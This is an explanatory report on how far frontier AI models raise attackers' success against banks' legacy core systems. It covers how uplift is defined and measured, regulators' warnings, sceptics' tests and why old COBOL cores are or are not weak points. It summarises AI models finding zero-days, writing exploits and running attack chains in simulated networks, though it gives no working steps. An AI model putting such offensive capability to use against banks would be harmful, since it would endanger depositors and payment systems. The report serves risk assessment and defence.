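# How much AI could help attackers against old banking systems, and how to measure it

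## Old banking systems and what "uplift" means

Many banks keep their accounts on software that programmers wrote decades ago and later staff have altered many times. Engineers call this a legacy system, a term for software or hardware still in use although it is old, hard to change or unsupported by its maker. AI models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Banks, their supervisors and AI companies want to know the uplift these models provide, which is how much they help someone attack an old banking system beyond what that person could already do.

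### A payment's route through a bank

When a tenant pays the rent from a phone, the app shows a balance and accepts the instruction, but it does not keep the accounts. It passes the instruction to connecting software, which translates it for the core banking system, the central software that keeps a bank's accounts and posts its transactions. The connecting software usually includes an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program makes requests of another. The core banking system checks the balance and debits the tenant. The instruction then goes through a gateway to a payment network, which routes it to the landlord's bank. The two banks settle with each other, often through accounts at the central bank, and the core banking system at the landlord's bank credits the landlord. Teaching slides from Digital AI Finance show a European salary payment taking much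 the same route, with at least six layers from the employer's payroll system to the employee's app. In that example, the final credit waits for a nightly batch run.

The layers differ a good deal in age. Another set of slides from Digital AI Finance sketches a typical bank as a modern app, a recent API gateway, a layer of connecting software from the early 2000s, and a core from the 1980s or 1990s in COBOL, a business programming language that dates from 1959. This is a teacher's sketch rather than a survey, but it fits what economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City have found. *Core Banking Systems and Options for Modernization* (Alcazar, Baird and colleagues, 2024) reports that many US banks and credit unions still use cores up to 40 years old. These run on mainframes, large central computers for high volumes of transactions.

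One bank's layers also depend on another's. On 16 November 2026, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, not an attack, delayed online banking for its customers and slowed payments for people at other banks. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reported that the other banks' systems were working, as was Zelle, the network that carried many of the payments. The delay affected anyone whose transaction had Chase at the other end.

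Banks keep old cores because the cores work and replacing them is risky. A full replacement takes several years and costs millions to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Alcazar and colleagues, and the system can go down or lose data during the move. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and $749.9 million moving off COBOL, which *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites as typical of the difficulty. Some banks replace the core in stages. Zions, a regional American bank, replaced its loan system first because customers see less of it, then moved deposits over branch by branch while the old and new systems ran side by side. Other banks keep the old core and "wrap" it, adding a newer system that handles modern services and passes transactions to the old one. This is often the least risky option, but it leaves the bank with two cores to maintain.

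Most smaller American banks rent their core system from a specialist provider instead of running their own. Three providers dominate that market, as Alcazar, Baird and colleagues found in *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers* (2024). This concentration may make it hard for a bank to switch. An old system at a small bank therefore often belongs to a vendor, which decides when to fix it.

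### Four things people call "legacy"

The word covers several conditions that have little in common apart from age, and they leave a bank exposed in different ways.

An end-of-life product is one whose maker no longer issues security fixes. If someone finds a new flaw in it, the bank cannot simply install a patch, but must replace the product, isolate it from other systems, pay for special support or leave the flaw in place. The consultancy Deloitte lists expiring maintenance and support contracts among the pressures on banks that have left their core platforms unchanged.

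A mainframe may be old in design and still have a maker that sells new models and issues fixes for them. In interviews for Coalition Greenwich's *Even AI can’t take down the mainframe*, bank executives called mainframes robust and reliable, and 27% of respondents planned to modernise their old applications while staying on the mainframe. These executives run the machines, so their praise is no substitute for a security test. Still, a bank with a supported mainframe can get fixes that are unavailable for an end-of-life product, even if the mainframe's design is thirty years older.

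Then there is custom code that few people understand, which may well run on a current machine. Lei and colleagues describe COBOL systems in which extensive changes for new business needs and new hardware have obscured what the code was for. Programmers made these changes without the original developers and often without documentation. No outside maker will send a fix for such a program, so the bank's own programmers have to understand it and write the fix themselves. AI may help them understand it. Lei and colleagues had a pair of AI models write explanations of open-source COBOL projects, and an AI judge rated the results as good as or better than the existing description for 9 of 11 projects. The models were small by the standards of late 2026. The same ability could help an intruder, but the intruder would first need a copy of the bank's code, which is not normally public.

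The last group is the ageing links between systems: the connecting software, scheduled file transfers and adaptors that join a new app to an old core. Even when the systems at both ends are in good order, the link may rely on assumptions from a time when only the bank's own staff and machines used it. Wrapping an old core adds more links. It can be hard to tell who owns a link, since it may sit between two departments or between a bank and its vendor.

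### Flaws, exploits and patches

A burglary can illustrate most of the remaining terms. If a company sells an office door lock whose latch gives way when someone slides a stiff card into the gap, the weak latch is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. The card is an exploit, a working means of using that flaw. As long as the company doesn't know about the flaw, it can't offer a fix, and the vulnerability is a zero-day. Once the company finds out, it can send its customers a better latch, which is the patch.

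A patch protects only the systems on which it is installed, and news of it tells attackers which flaw to look for in the rest. Security researchers call a flaw that is known but not yet patched everywhere an N-day. Anyone slow to install patches is exposed to N-days for longer, so an attacker does not always need a zero-day.

To get the money, the burglar has to enter the building, open the office, open the safe and leave. In computing, this sequence from first entry to the attacker's goal is called the attack chain. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the burglar has a 1 in 2 chance of entering the building, a 1 in 10 chance of opening the office once inside, and a 1 in 50 chance of emptying the safe and getting away once the office is open. The whole burglary then succeeds 1 time in 1,000. With a tool that opens the office 9 times in 10, it succeeds 9 times in 1,000. That is nine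 times as often, but success is still rare because the tool doesn't help with the safe.

### What uplift compares

Uplift is the difference AI makes to what an attacker achieves, compared with the same attacker without it. Where an attack either succeeds or fails, the simplest measure is:

uplift = (chance of success with AI) − (chance of success without AI)

Both terms have to refer to the same attacker, target, amount of time and other tools. The second term is the baseline, and much of the disagreement about AI and hacking comes from people choosing different baselines. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, described uplift to malicious actors as help towards serious harm that they "couldn't have received from other sources", and gave internet search engines as an example of such a source. But an attacker in late 2026 can also use older AI models.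 A new model may add a great deal to what an attacker can do with a search engine, but much less to what they can do with a model released six months earlier.

A demonstration without a baseline therefore shows what a model can do, but it does not measure uplift. The distinction matters most when the attacker is a novice. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked a new model to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. Nobody tested whether the same engineers could do this without the model. They probably could not have done it in one night, so the uplift on that task was probably large. However, engineers at a leading AI company are not typical novices, and an exploit is only one step in an attack chain.

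An expert's baseline is already high, so the formula can miss most of the gain from AI. For example, AI might raise a specialist's success rate from 6 in 10 to 7 in 10 while cutting the time per attempt from two weeks to a day. The success rate barely changes, but the specialist can now try more than ten times as many targets in a year. Studies of experts therefore need to measure time, cost and number of targets as well as successes.

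An AI agent, a model that uses tools and carries out many steps without a person directing each one, is harder to fit into the definition because there is no "same attacker without AI" to compare it with. The sensible baseline is what the person behind it would otherwise have done, whether that was hiring someone, using ordinary hacking tools or not attacking at all. Carlini and colleagues say that their model found almost all the vulnerabilities they describe with no human help after a first instruction. People had still chosen the software, prepared an isolated computer for the work and arranged for specialists to check the more serious findings before reporting them. Claims that a model worked "alone" sometimes cover only the steps between this setup and the checking.

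Mills (2026), in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, reported in October that large American banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts. The customers had generally handed over their own passwords. This is a real concern for the banks, but these agents are not attacking anything and need no vulnerability or exploit.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

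On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group of partners, including JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in their own systems first. None of the published examples came from a bank's systems, but security specialists in BusinessWorld's *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* soon inferred a risk to banks from the industry's mix of new tools with decades-old software and its reliance on the same few vendors.

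On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury in Washington. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the officials wanted to make sure the banks knew of the possible risks and were taking precautions, and they had called in the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, among others. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later confirmed the meeting in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*. Bowman also noted that the model could help a bank find its own weaknesses or help an attacker exploit them, and that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to it.

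On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations and reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that partners had so far found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that detect requests about cybersecurity and pass them to a weaker model. Vetted defenders could use the same underlying model without those safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI similarly gave only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

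Citing national security, the US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Kutler and Weldon (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that access began to return the next day. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions.

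By November, people were ready to blame AI for ordinary breakdowns. After a week when Microsoft's email service failed, American flights stopped for several hours and Chase's systems faltered, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on television that AI was the cause. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin heard the theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry, and that in the same interview he was "98%" certain there had been no cyberattack. Chase, Microsoft and the aviation authority each gave a different explanation, and none blamed AI.

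## Three views of how much AI helps attackers

In the summer of 2026, European financial authorities concluded that AI would give attackers an advantage over banks for some years. Sceptics looked at much the same evidence and thought the new models had changed less than Anthropic suggested, or that older and cheaper models could already do much of the same work. Anthropic expected defenders to gain most in the end. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. The authorities compared attackers with defenders, the sceptics compared one model with earlier ones, and Anthropic forecast the balance between attackers and defenders once both had learned to use the tools.

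### Attackers gain the advantage for some years

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the EU body that looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole, rather than to single banks. Its General Board adopted a formal warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), on 25 June. The ESRB explains the reasoning behind the warning in a longer analysis, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

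The ESRB expects AI to find so many serious flaws that banks' way of prioritising fixes will stop working. In the past, finding a serious flaw in widely used software was slow work for a few specialists, who usually told the maker privately and allowed about 90 days for a patch before publishing. Banks built their routines around that pace. Their staff judge each new vulnerability by its severity, how likely attackers are to use it and what it would do to the bank, then fix the worst and leave the rest for later. A bank with too many urgent patches must either install them without proper tests, which can cause an outage, or test them properly and stay exposed in the meantime. Leaving minor flaws for later is also risky, because an attacker can sometimes combine several of them into a serious one.

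Published counts of vulnerabilities are consistent with this first step. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reports almost 20 new critical vulnerabilities a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026, compared with averages of about 10 a day in 2022–25 and seven in 2018–21. It cautions that the count also rises as the software industry grows and more people look for flaws.

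Banks also have less time to fix the growing number of flaws. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a vulnerability into a dependable exploit, and banks used that delay to test and install the patch. The ESRB estimates that developing an exploit takes minutes or hours with a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day. At worst, an attacker can exploit the flaw that a patch reveals before the bank has finished testing and installing the patch.

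AI also makes attacks cheaper, which the ESRB describes as lowering the "price of admission". A group that could never have mounted an advanced attack can now aim one at a chosen bank on a small budget, so banks have to take more groups seriously. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack chain uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. At mid-2026 prices, those tokens cost $5,000–$10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other frontier models, and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest models.

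Those are prices for an attempt, however, and what matters to an attacker is the price of a success:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

In a made-up example, a $7,500 attempt that works 3 times in 10 costs $25,000 per success, while a $75 attempt that works once in 1,000 costs $75,000 per success. In the simulated attacks that Aldasoro and colleagues cite, only Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the whole network, and only in some attempts. The $50 attack may therefore not save attackers money yet.

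Defenders can use the same models, but the ESRB thought they would benefit more slowly. A bank has to keep its services running, follow rules on testing and approving changes, and wait for vendors and open-source projects to write patches. It may also depend on legacy systems that are hard to secure because they were designed without security in mind. Small banks are at the greatest disadvantage because the cost of security tools, specialist staff and dealing with regulators does not fall in proportion to a bank's size. The ESRB also feared that European banks might not get the best models at all, and the American export controls of June had just shown how quickly a defender could lose access.

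These problems extend beyond individual banks to the whole financial system because many banks run the same or very similar software and rely on the same few cloud companies. A single flaw can therefore expose much of the sector. Most cyberattacks on finance have hit one institution at a time. The ESRB argues that stability has depended on attacks rarely succeeding, seldom overlapping, and taking substantial resources to coordinate. If attacks become easy and frequent, several banks could be down at once, perhaps along with a payment system that has no ready substitute. People might then move their money out of banks they no longer trust. The ESRB knows of no fully effective way to manage such an event.

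Aldasoro and colleagues add a reason why equal access to AI might not restore the balance. Defenders must protect every system all the time because an attacker needs only one way in. A tool that makes a way in easier to find can therefore favour attackers even if both sides adopt it at the same speed.

In an invented example, a bank has 200 systems that outsiders can reach, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing a usable flaw. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if AI also helps the bank cut the chance for each system to 0.1%, the chance of at least one flaw falls to about 18%. The argument also applies mainly to getting in. After that, the attacker has to complete every remaining step of the attack chain, and the bank may need to notice only one of them in time.

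The BIS paper gives another reason why defenders could fall behind. A company that finds and reports a flaw in shared software pays for the search, but everyone who uses the software benefits. Companies acting alone will probably search less than would be best for the financial system, so there is a case for banks and authorities to do some of this work together.

Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. By the end of August, he had warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter that frontier AI might greatly change how quickly, widely and cheaply attackers can strike, and that this could shake confidence across whole markets, according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). Like the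 ESRB, he singled out the financial system's reliance on a few outside providers. He asked firms to prepare for disruption at several companies at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems from bare machines, according to Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026).

That report's headline could mislead. In the FSB's summary (2026), cyber risk appears to be the most immediate concern about frontier AI, not the most immediate one facing the financial system. The same letter also discussed government debt, private credit and investors' growing use of borrowed money at length.

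The weakest part of this case is the evidence from real attacks. The ESRB concedes in a footnote that data on real-world use of these models are limited, though it finds them consistent. It also qualifies the warning's statement that the models can carry out "fully automated" attacks, explaining that people can build AI agents into a process that then runs without them, but that this does not make the entire attack chain autonomous. The board's scenarios are illustrations without probabilities. In the mildest, criminals using AI bankrupt some cryptocurrency firms, but most of the banks they attack suffer only minor losses and just one fails.

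Four analysts at the European Central Bank (ECB) similarly found in November that defenders could be at a disadvantage, at least in the near term. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* reports that Chinese models, which users can often download and modify, had matched Mythos on simpler security tests within four months of its release. Only the most advanced models could manage the harder tests. The analysts' record of real attacks covers those with a political dimension or involving critical infrastructure. It leaves out many ransomware attacks made for money, which is a serious gap when studying what criminals do to banks.

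### The change is smaller or older than claimed

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Its paper, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate abilities and reaches a different answer for each.

The evidence supported the claims about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index and plotted the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

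On the old trend, a model this good at writing exploits would have arrived around November 2026, seven months after April, so banks lost some months to prepare for a danger that was coming anyway. An average over many tests can hide large jumps on particular tasks. Carlini and colleagues gave an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

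The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published for 21 large organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the rise must have come from many more people searching. The count also doesn't measure how much an older model would have found with the same money.

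AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding flaws, tried to answer that more directly. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to other models, most of them small and cheap. All eight detected the best-known flaw, including one model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied widely on a subtler flaw, which one small model explained fully while another classified the code as sound. Fort concludes that the surrounding system, with its expertise in where to look and how to check, matters more than the model. Many cheap models searching everywhere might find more than one highly capable model that has to guess where to start.

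A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the code. AISLE tested six models on both versions, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code but raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, and only one model got every run right.

False alarms matter little when someone has already picked out the right piece of code, but they can ruin a search. If a program has 10,000 sections, five of them flawed, and a model catches all five but wrongly flags one in ten of the others, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms, or 200 for every real flaw. Fort accepts this and takes it as further proof that the system around the model has to filter them out.

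Semgrep, which also sells code-checking tools, tested the models itself and made the same objection. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave three leading models and two open ones the whole files that contained two of the Mythos flaws, and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. The models named the right section of code as their main finding in only three of 80 attempts, and none fully explained the flaw. When Semgrep showed them only the right section, all three leading models recognised one of the flaws every time, but one of them still missed the other flaw in all eight tries.

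Both companies have products to sell, and neither reproduced Anthropic's working conditions, in which Carlini and colleagues let their model run the program, test whether suspected flaws were real and pass its reports to a second copy for checking. Even so, the two tests' results are consistent with each other. In April 2026 a cheap model could often recognise a serious flaw once somebody had pointed to the right place, but finding that place was much harder. Small models already gave considerable help to an expert who could narrow the search, so Mythos Preview may have added less for that expert than for a novice.

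Sceptics most often cite curl, software that other programs use to transfer data over the internet. Its maintainers had already run several AI tools over the code when Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI, and curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it found problems any better than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI thinks this is because earlier AI was already good at finding vulnerabilities and had left few to find. If so, the improvement in AI's ability to find them is no smaller than it seemed, but it began before Mythos Preview.

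The curl result is a poor guide to what the same model would find in a bank. Curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, and anyone can read its code. People outside a bank may never have read the bank's own COBOL programs, so even a modest tool could find many flaws in them if it had access to the code.

Early users also found that the models needed skilled people. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, used the new models to find 75 flaws in its products, compared with the usual five to ten a month. However, about 30% of the models' reports were false. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, which sells automated security testing, called a model "a brain without a body". This suggests that novices would struggle to use one. Palo Alto's chief product officer, Lee Klarich, said experienced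 attackers would not face the same learning curve because they already know how to exploit software.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and no catastrophe followed. Martin reports that software makers issued many more patches over the summer, but that by 1 September nobody had observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions made in April. It is weaker evidence against the ESRB's warning, which covers several years and assumes that attackers will eventually get comparable models.

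Epoch AI concluded that the abilities of Mythos "aren't just 'hype'" and that, if they became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. It agrees with the ESRB on that point.

### Defenders gain most in the end

Anthropic bases its optimism on the history of security tools, most of which have helped defenders more than attackers. Carlini and colleagues use the example of fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to other software and detect crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared when they came into large-scale use, but they helped defenders more. Projects such as OSS-Fuzz now run them on important open-source software, and security specialists regard fuzzers as basic tools. The Anthropic researchers expect that language models will also help defenders more "eventually",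 once attackers and defenders have settled into a new balance.

Their main reason is that defenders can act earlier. A software maker can use a model to find flaws in new code and fix them before release, so attackers never get to exploit them. A good fix also protects everyone who installs it for as long as they run the software, while an exploit becomes less useful as the patch spreads. Aldasoro and colleagues note that AI suits both attack and defence because computers produce logs and error messages, which a model can read to learn quickly whether a step has worked.

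All this is most convincing if fewer and fewer flaws remain to be found. Repeated searches of the same program should then find less each time, as they seem to have done with curl. But each new model may find flaws that the last one missed, and programmers keep writing new code. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the recent surge in fixes will last.

Attackers may gain more from Mythos Preview than they did from fuzzers, which weakens the comparison between the two. A fuzzer finds crashes, and a person then has to work out whether an attacker could use a crash and write the exploit. Mythos Preview can do that work too. Anthropic also sells its models to defenders, which gives it a commercial reason to expect defenders to win.

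The harder problem for banks is the age of their systems. Checking code before release does not help with a core banking system that went into service in 1985. The bank has to find the flaws in a running system, repair code that few of its staff understand, and avoid disrupting the payments that depend on it. AI can help with each of those tasks, but banks will benefit later than companies writing new software.

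The ESRB agrees with Anthropic that the models will be more useful for defence than for attack in the long run, as with earlier changes in technology. They differ about the nearer term. Carlini and colleagues wrote that attackers could gain more in the short term "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models", and that the transition might be tumultuous in any case. On this view, careful release could change who gains more. The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, because banks are slow to change and because attackers will probably get similar models eventually through leaks, theft, their own development or open release.

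If the ESRB is right, holding a model back only delays attackers, and the outcome depends on how much banks repair in the meantime. Chinese developers took four months to match Mythos on simpler tests, which suggests that the delay may be short. Neither Anthropic nor the ESRB says when defenders should gain the advantage, so that forecast is hard to prove wrong.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

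One question is whether old banking systems are an unusually weak point. The ESRB lists them among the things that slow defenders down, but most of the flaws that AI developers have publicly described are in open-source software, where a model can read the code. A COBOL core may hold many flaws that nobody has looked for, but it may also be out of reach for an attacker who has neither the code nor a way into the network.

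People also differ on what held attackers back before. The ESRB's "price of admission" matters most if many groups wanted to attack banks but lacked the skill or staff. Klarich's remark about experienced attackers suggests that the serious ones already had the skill. If their main difficulty was getting the money out unnoticed, a better way of writing exploits would help them less.

The size of the uplift is uncertain because the studies used different baselines. Epoch AI compared a model with the trend for models, AISLE compared small models with a large one, and Aldasoro and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack without saying what it would have cost before. Measuring uplift requires giving the same task to similar attackers with and without AI, and none of the studies did this.

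It is also unclear whether test results carry over to real targets. The ESRB and BIS papers both rely on simulated networks built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A large bank has people watching for intruders, so an attacker there has to avoid being noticed as well as find a way through.

The last question is whether defenders can fix flaws as fast as they are found. Anthropic's long-run forecast depends on this, since attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed. Better AI could help write patches faster, but the bank would still have to test them, find a time to install them and, in many cases, wait for a vendor to supply them. For an end-of-life product, the vendor may never supply one.

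## Are old banking systems an unusually weak point?

The security specialists who worried in April about banks' decades-old software are right only if old systems are common in banks and less secure than newer ones, and AI widens that difference. Supervisors have good evidence that old systems are common. They have published much less about how secure those systems are, and many commonly quoted figures count breakdowns rather than measure security.

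### What the official figures measure

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, found that 92% of them relied on legacy technology. FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK’s financial firms still rely on legacy tech* reports that 58% of firms relied on some old systems, 33% said most of their technology was old, and 8% had none. The survey predates today's AI models, and it measures how common old technology is, not how secure it is. Because legacy systems are so common, finding them at most firms that suffer a break-in would not show that they are easier to attack. If age made no difference, about 92 of every 100 of those firms would still have them.

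In an earlier FCA survey, nearly 300 firms reported a 138% rise in technology outages over a year and an 18% rise in cyber incidents, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Megan Butler, then the FCA's executive director of supervision, said the cause was often "classic systems and control failures" rather than the technology, in a speech quoted in Financial Reporter's *FCA sees 'no end in sight' to escalating IT failures*. DIGIT reports two findings from the same speech that are relevant to security: a third of firms did no regular cyber assessments, and nearly half did not upgrade or retire old IT. Nobody counted the flaws that these poor practices left.

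The FCA later studied technology changes at firms. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, it found that change caused 24% of the most serious incidents affecting customers, and that firms relying on legacy technology while making changes had more incidents. These findings again measure unreliability. The link with legacy technology is also only a correlation, since the firms with the most old technology may attempt the hardest changes. The findings matter indirectly for security because installing a patch is also a change.

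British members of parliament heard much the same in July 2019, during an inquiry into IT failures at financial firms. Lyndon Nelson of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, told them that firms used legacy software "extensively" and that some were still writing over code from the 1970s. According to QA Financial, the regulator had evidence that outdated systems lower operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep vital services running, or restore them, in a breakdown or an attack. The inquiry, however, was about breakdowns.

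The ECB came closer to a finding about security when it criticised banks' continued reliance on end-of-life systems for critical business processes, as Finextra reported. The criticism came from a review of banks' own assessments, which the ECB thought "too optimistic" in some areas. End-of-life systems get no security fixes, so relying on them is a real weakness. But the finding is some years old and does not show how many such systems the banks had.

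More recent ECB documents do not fill the gap. In its 2025 review of the banks it supervises, the ECB (2025) criticised long-standing deficiencies in risk reporting and the information systems behind it. This criticism is mainly about whether a bank can compile correct figures on its own risks. The ECB's *IT Risk Questionnaire (ITRQ) Publication* (2026) lists the questions banks had to answer about their technology in 2025, but not their answers. In July 2026 the ECB (2026) asked large banks to submit plans by 31 October for strengthening their defences, including by replacing or updating "legacy, unsupported or end-of-life technologies". It intends to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. If it published totals, they would be more useful than any of the surveys above.

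The widest count of technology incidents at financial firms comes from the European Supervisory Authorities (2026), the EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to report major incidents, meaning those that badly affect systems behind critical or important services. Firms reported 3,383 in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. System failures made up 51% of these, external events 27% and cybersecurity 10%, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*.

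That leaves roughly 340 cybersecurity incidents among nearly 19,000 firms. According to NoCash, which reprints part of the authorities' report, a third of the attacks flooded a service with traffic until it stopped responding, which can happen to a system of any age. Another 31% involved stealing or altering data, including identity theft. The 51% for system failures covers both new and old systems, and the authorities suggest that the complexity of firms' technology may explain the figure.

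*Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), a summary by the Spanish securities regulator CNMV, takes the low number of cybersecurity incidents as a sign that existing defences work. It also notes that two-thirds of all incidents caused little or no disruption, and that countries and sectors differed in how they reported incidents. Its interpretation is reasonable for 2025, but all these incidents happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they are more useful as a baseline for later years than as evidence that defences will keep working.

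### Where age makes a difference

New software also has many flaws. The ESRB expects AI to find critical vulnerabilities in both new and legacy systems, including some previously considered fully secure after exhaustive testing. The argument that old banking systems are unusually exposed therefore depends less on how many flaws they have than on what a bank can do once someone finds one.

End-of-life products show this most clearly. Suppose that researchers find ten flaws a year in each of two products. The first product's maker supplies fixes immediately and the bank installs each one after 30 days, so the product averages fewer than one open flaw at a time (10 × 30/365 ≈ 0.8). The second is end-of-life, and after two years without fixes it has 20 open flaws. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, both numbers double, to 1.6 and 40, and the bank with the end-of-life product has 20 more flaws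 to work around. These numbers are invented and assume that people search both products equally hard, but researchers and attackers may pay little attention to a product that few organisations still use.

A supported mainframe does not have this problem, but the bank's own programs on it may, if nobody left understands them well enough to fix them. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) notes that the developers who built these systems retired years ago and that fewer people understand COBOL every year. Anthropic was promoting its own coding tool, but independent researchers describe the same shortage.

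A newcomer also can't rely on the documentation. Lei and colleagues searched 2,316 functions (named blocks of code) in open-source COBOL projects for comments in which the original programmers explained the code correctly. They kept 243 functions, about one in ten. Banks may document their code better than volunteers do, but no public figures show this.

Old programs also contain mistakes that other systems have come to depend on. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) uses the term "broken-as-usual" for cases where a program departs from its original definition but the departure has become part of the product. Test data often cover only a few real situations, so a programmer may not discover such a case until a repair breaks something. These cases make it harder for a security team to tell a flaw from a feature, and riskier to fix the flaw.

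However, most people cannot directly reach a core banking system, because the software between it and the app passes on only certain kinds of request. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) notes that even programmers usually reach a mainframe through restricted terminals and submit work in batches. Banks can also divide their networks so that someone who gets into one part cannot move freely to the next. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) recommends more of this, along with closer monitoring of who has access to what.

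Transaction controls also help. A bank can set a limit on payments, require a second person to approve large ones, and compare its records with those of other banks afterwards. These controls apply regardless of the age of the program that handles the payment. A thief gains less from a flaw in a COBOL program if the bank would stop or reverse the resulting transfer.

The protection that restricted access gives old systems depends on how often it fails. ADVISORI's *ECB requires action plan on AI-enabled cyber threats by 31 October 2026*, a consultancy's summary of the ECB's letter, reports that the ECB assumes attackers will get through a bank's outer defences. The summary lists replacing legacy systems and isolating them as alternatives, which implies that an old system can be acceptable if the bank isolates it well enough. If so, age matters less than isolation, and two banks with identical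 forty-year-old cores could face quite different risks.

### The argument from obscurity

People who think old core banking systems are safer than they look often point out that outsiders know little about them. Few programmers learn COBOL, and banks don't publish their programs. AI models are trained on public text and code, so they should have learned little about these systems either.

This argument conflates two kinds of obscurity. The language is unfamiliar, and the bank keeps its programs secret. AI is reducing the first kind, because a criminal who has never seen COBOL can ask a model to explain it, just as a new employee at the bank can. Anthropic argues for modernisation on the grounds that understanding old code used to cost more than rewriting it and that AI has reversed this. If that is right, understanding the code has become cheaper for anyone who has it.

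A model that knows the language still needs access to a particular bank's programs to read them. Without that access, it has to work from what the system reveals to outsiders, which is much harder than the code reading in most published demonstrations. Secrecy therefore hinders attackers, but a bank should not rely on it. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy obtains its design, and security engineers have since applied the idea to other systems. Over forty years, many employees, contractors and vendors may have held copies of a bank's code. If a copy leaks, the bank cannot make the code secret again, and rewriting the program could take years.

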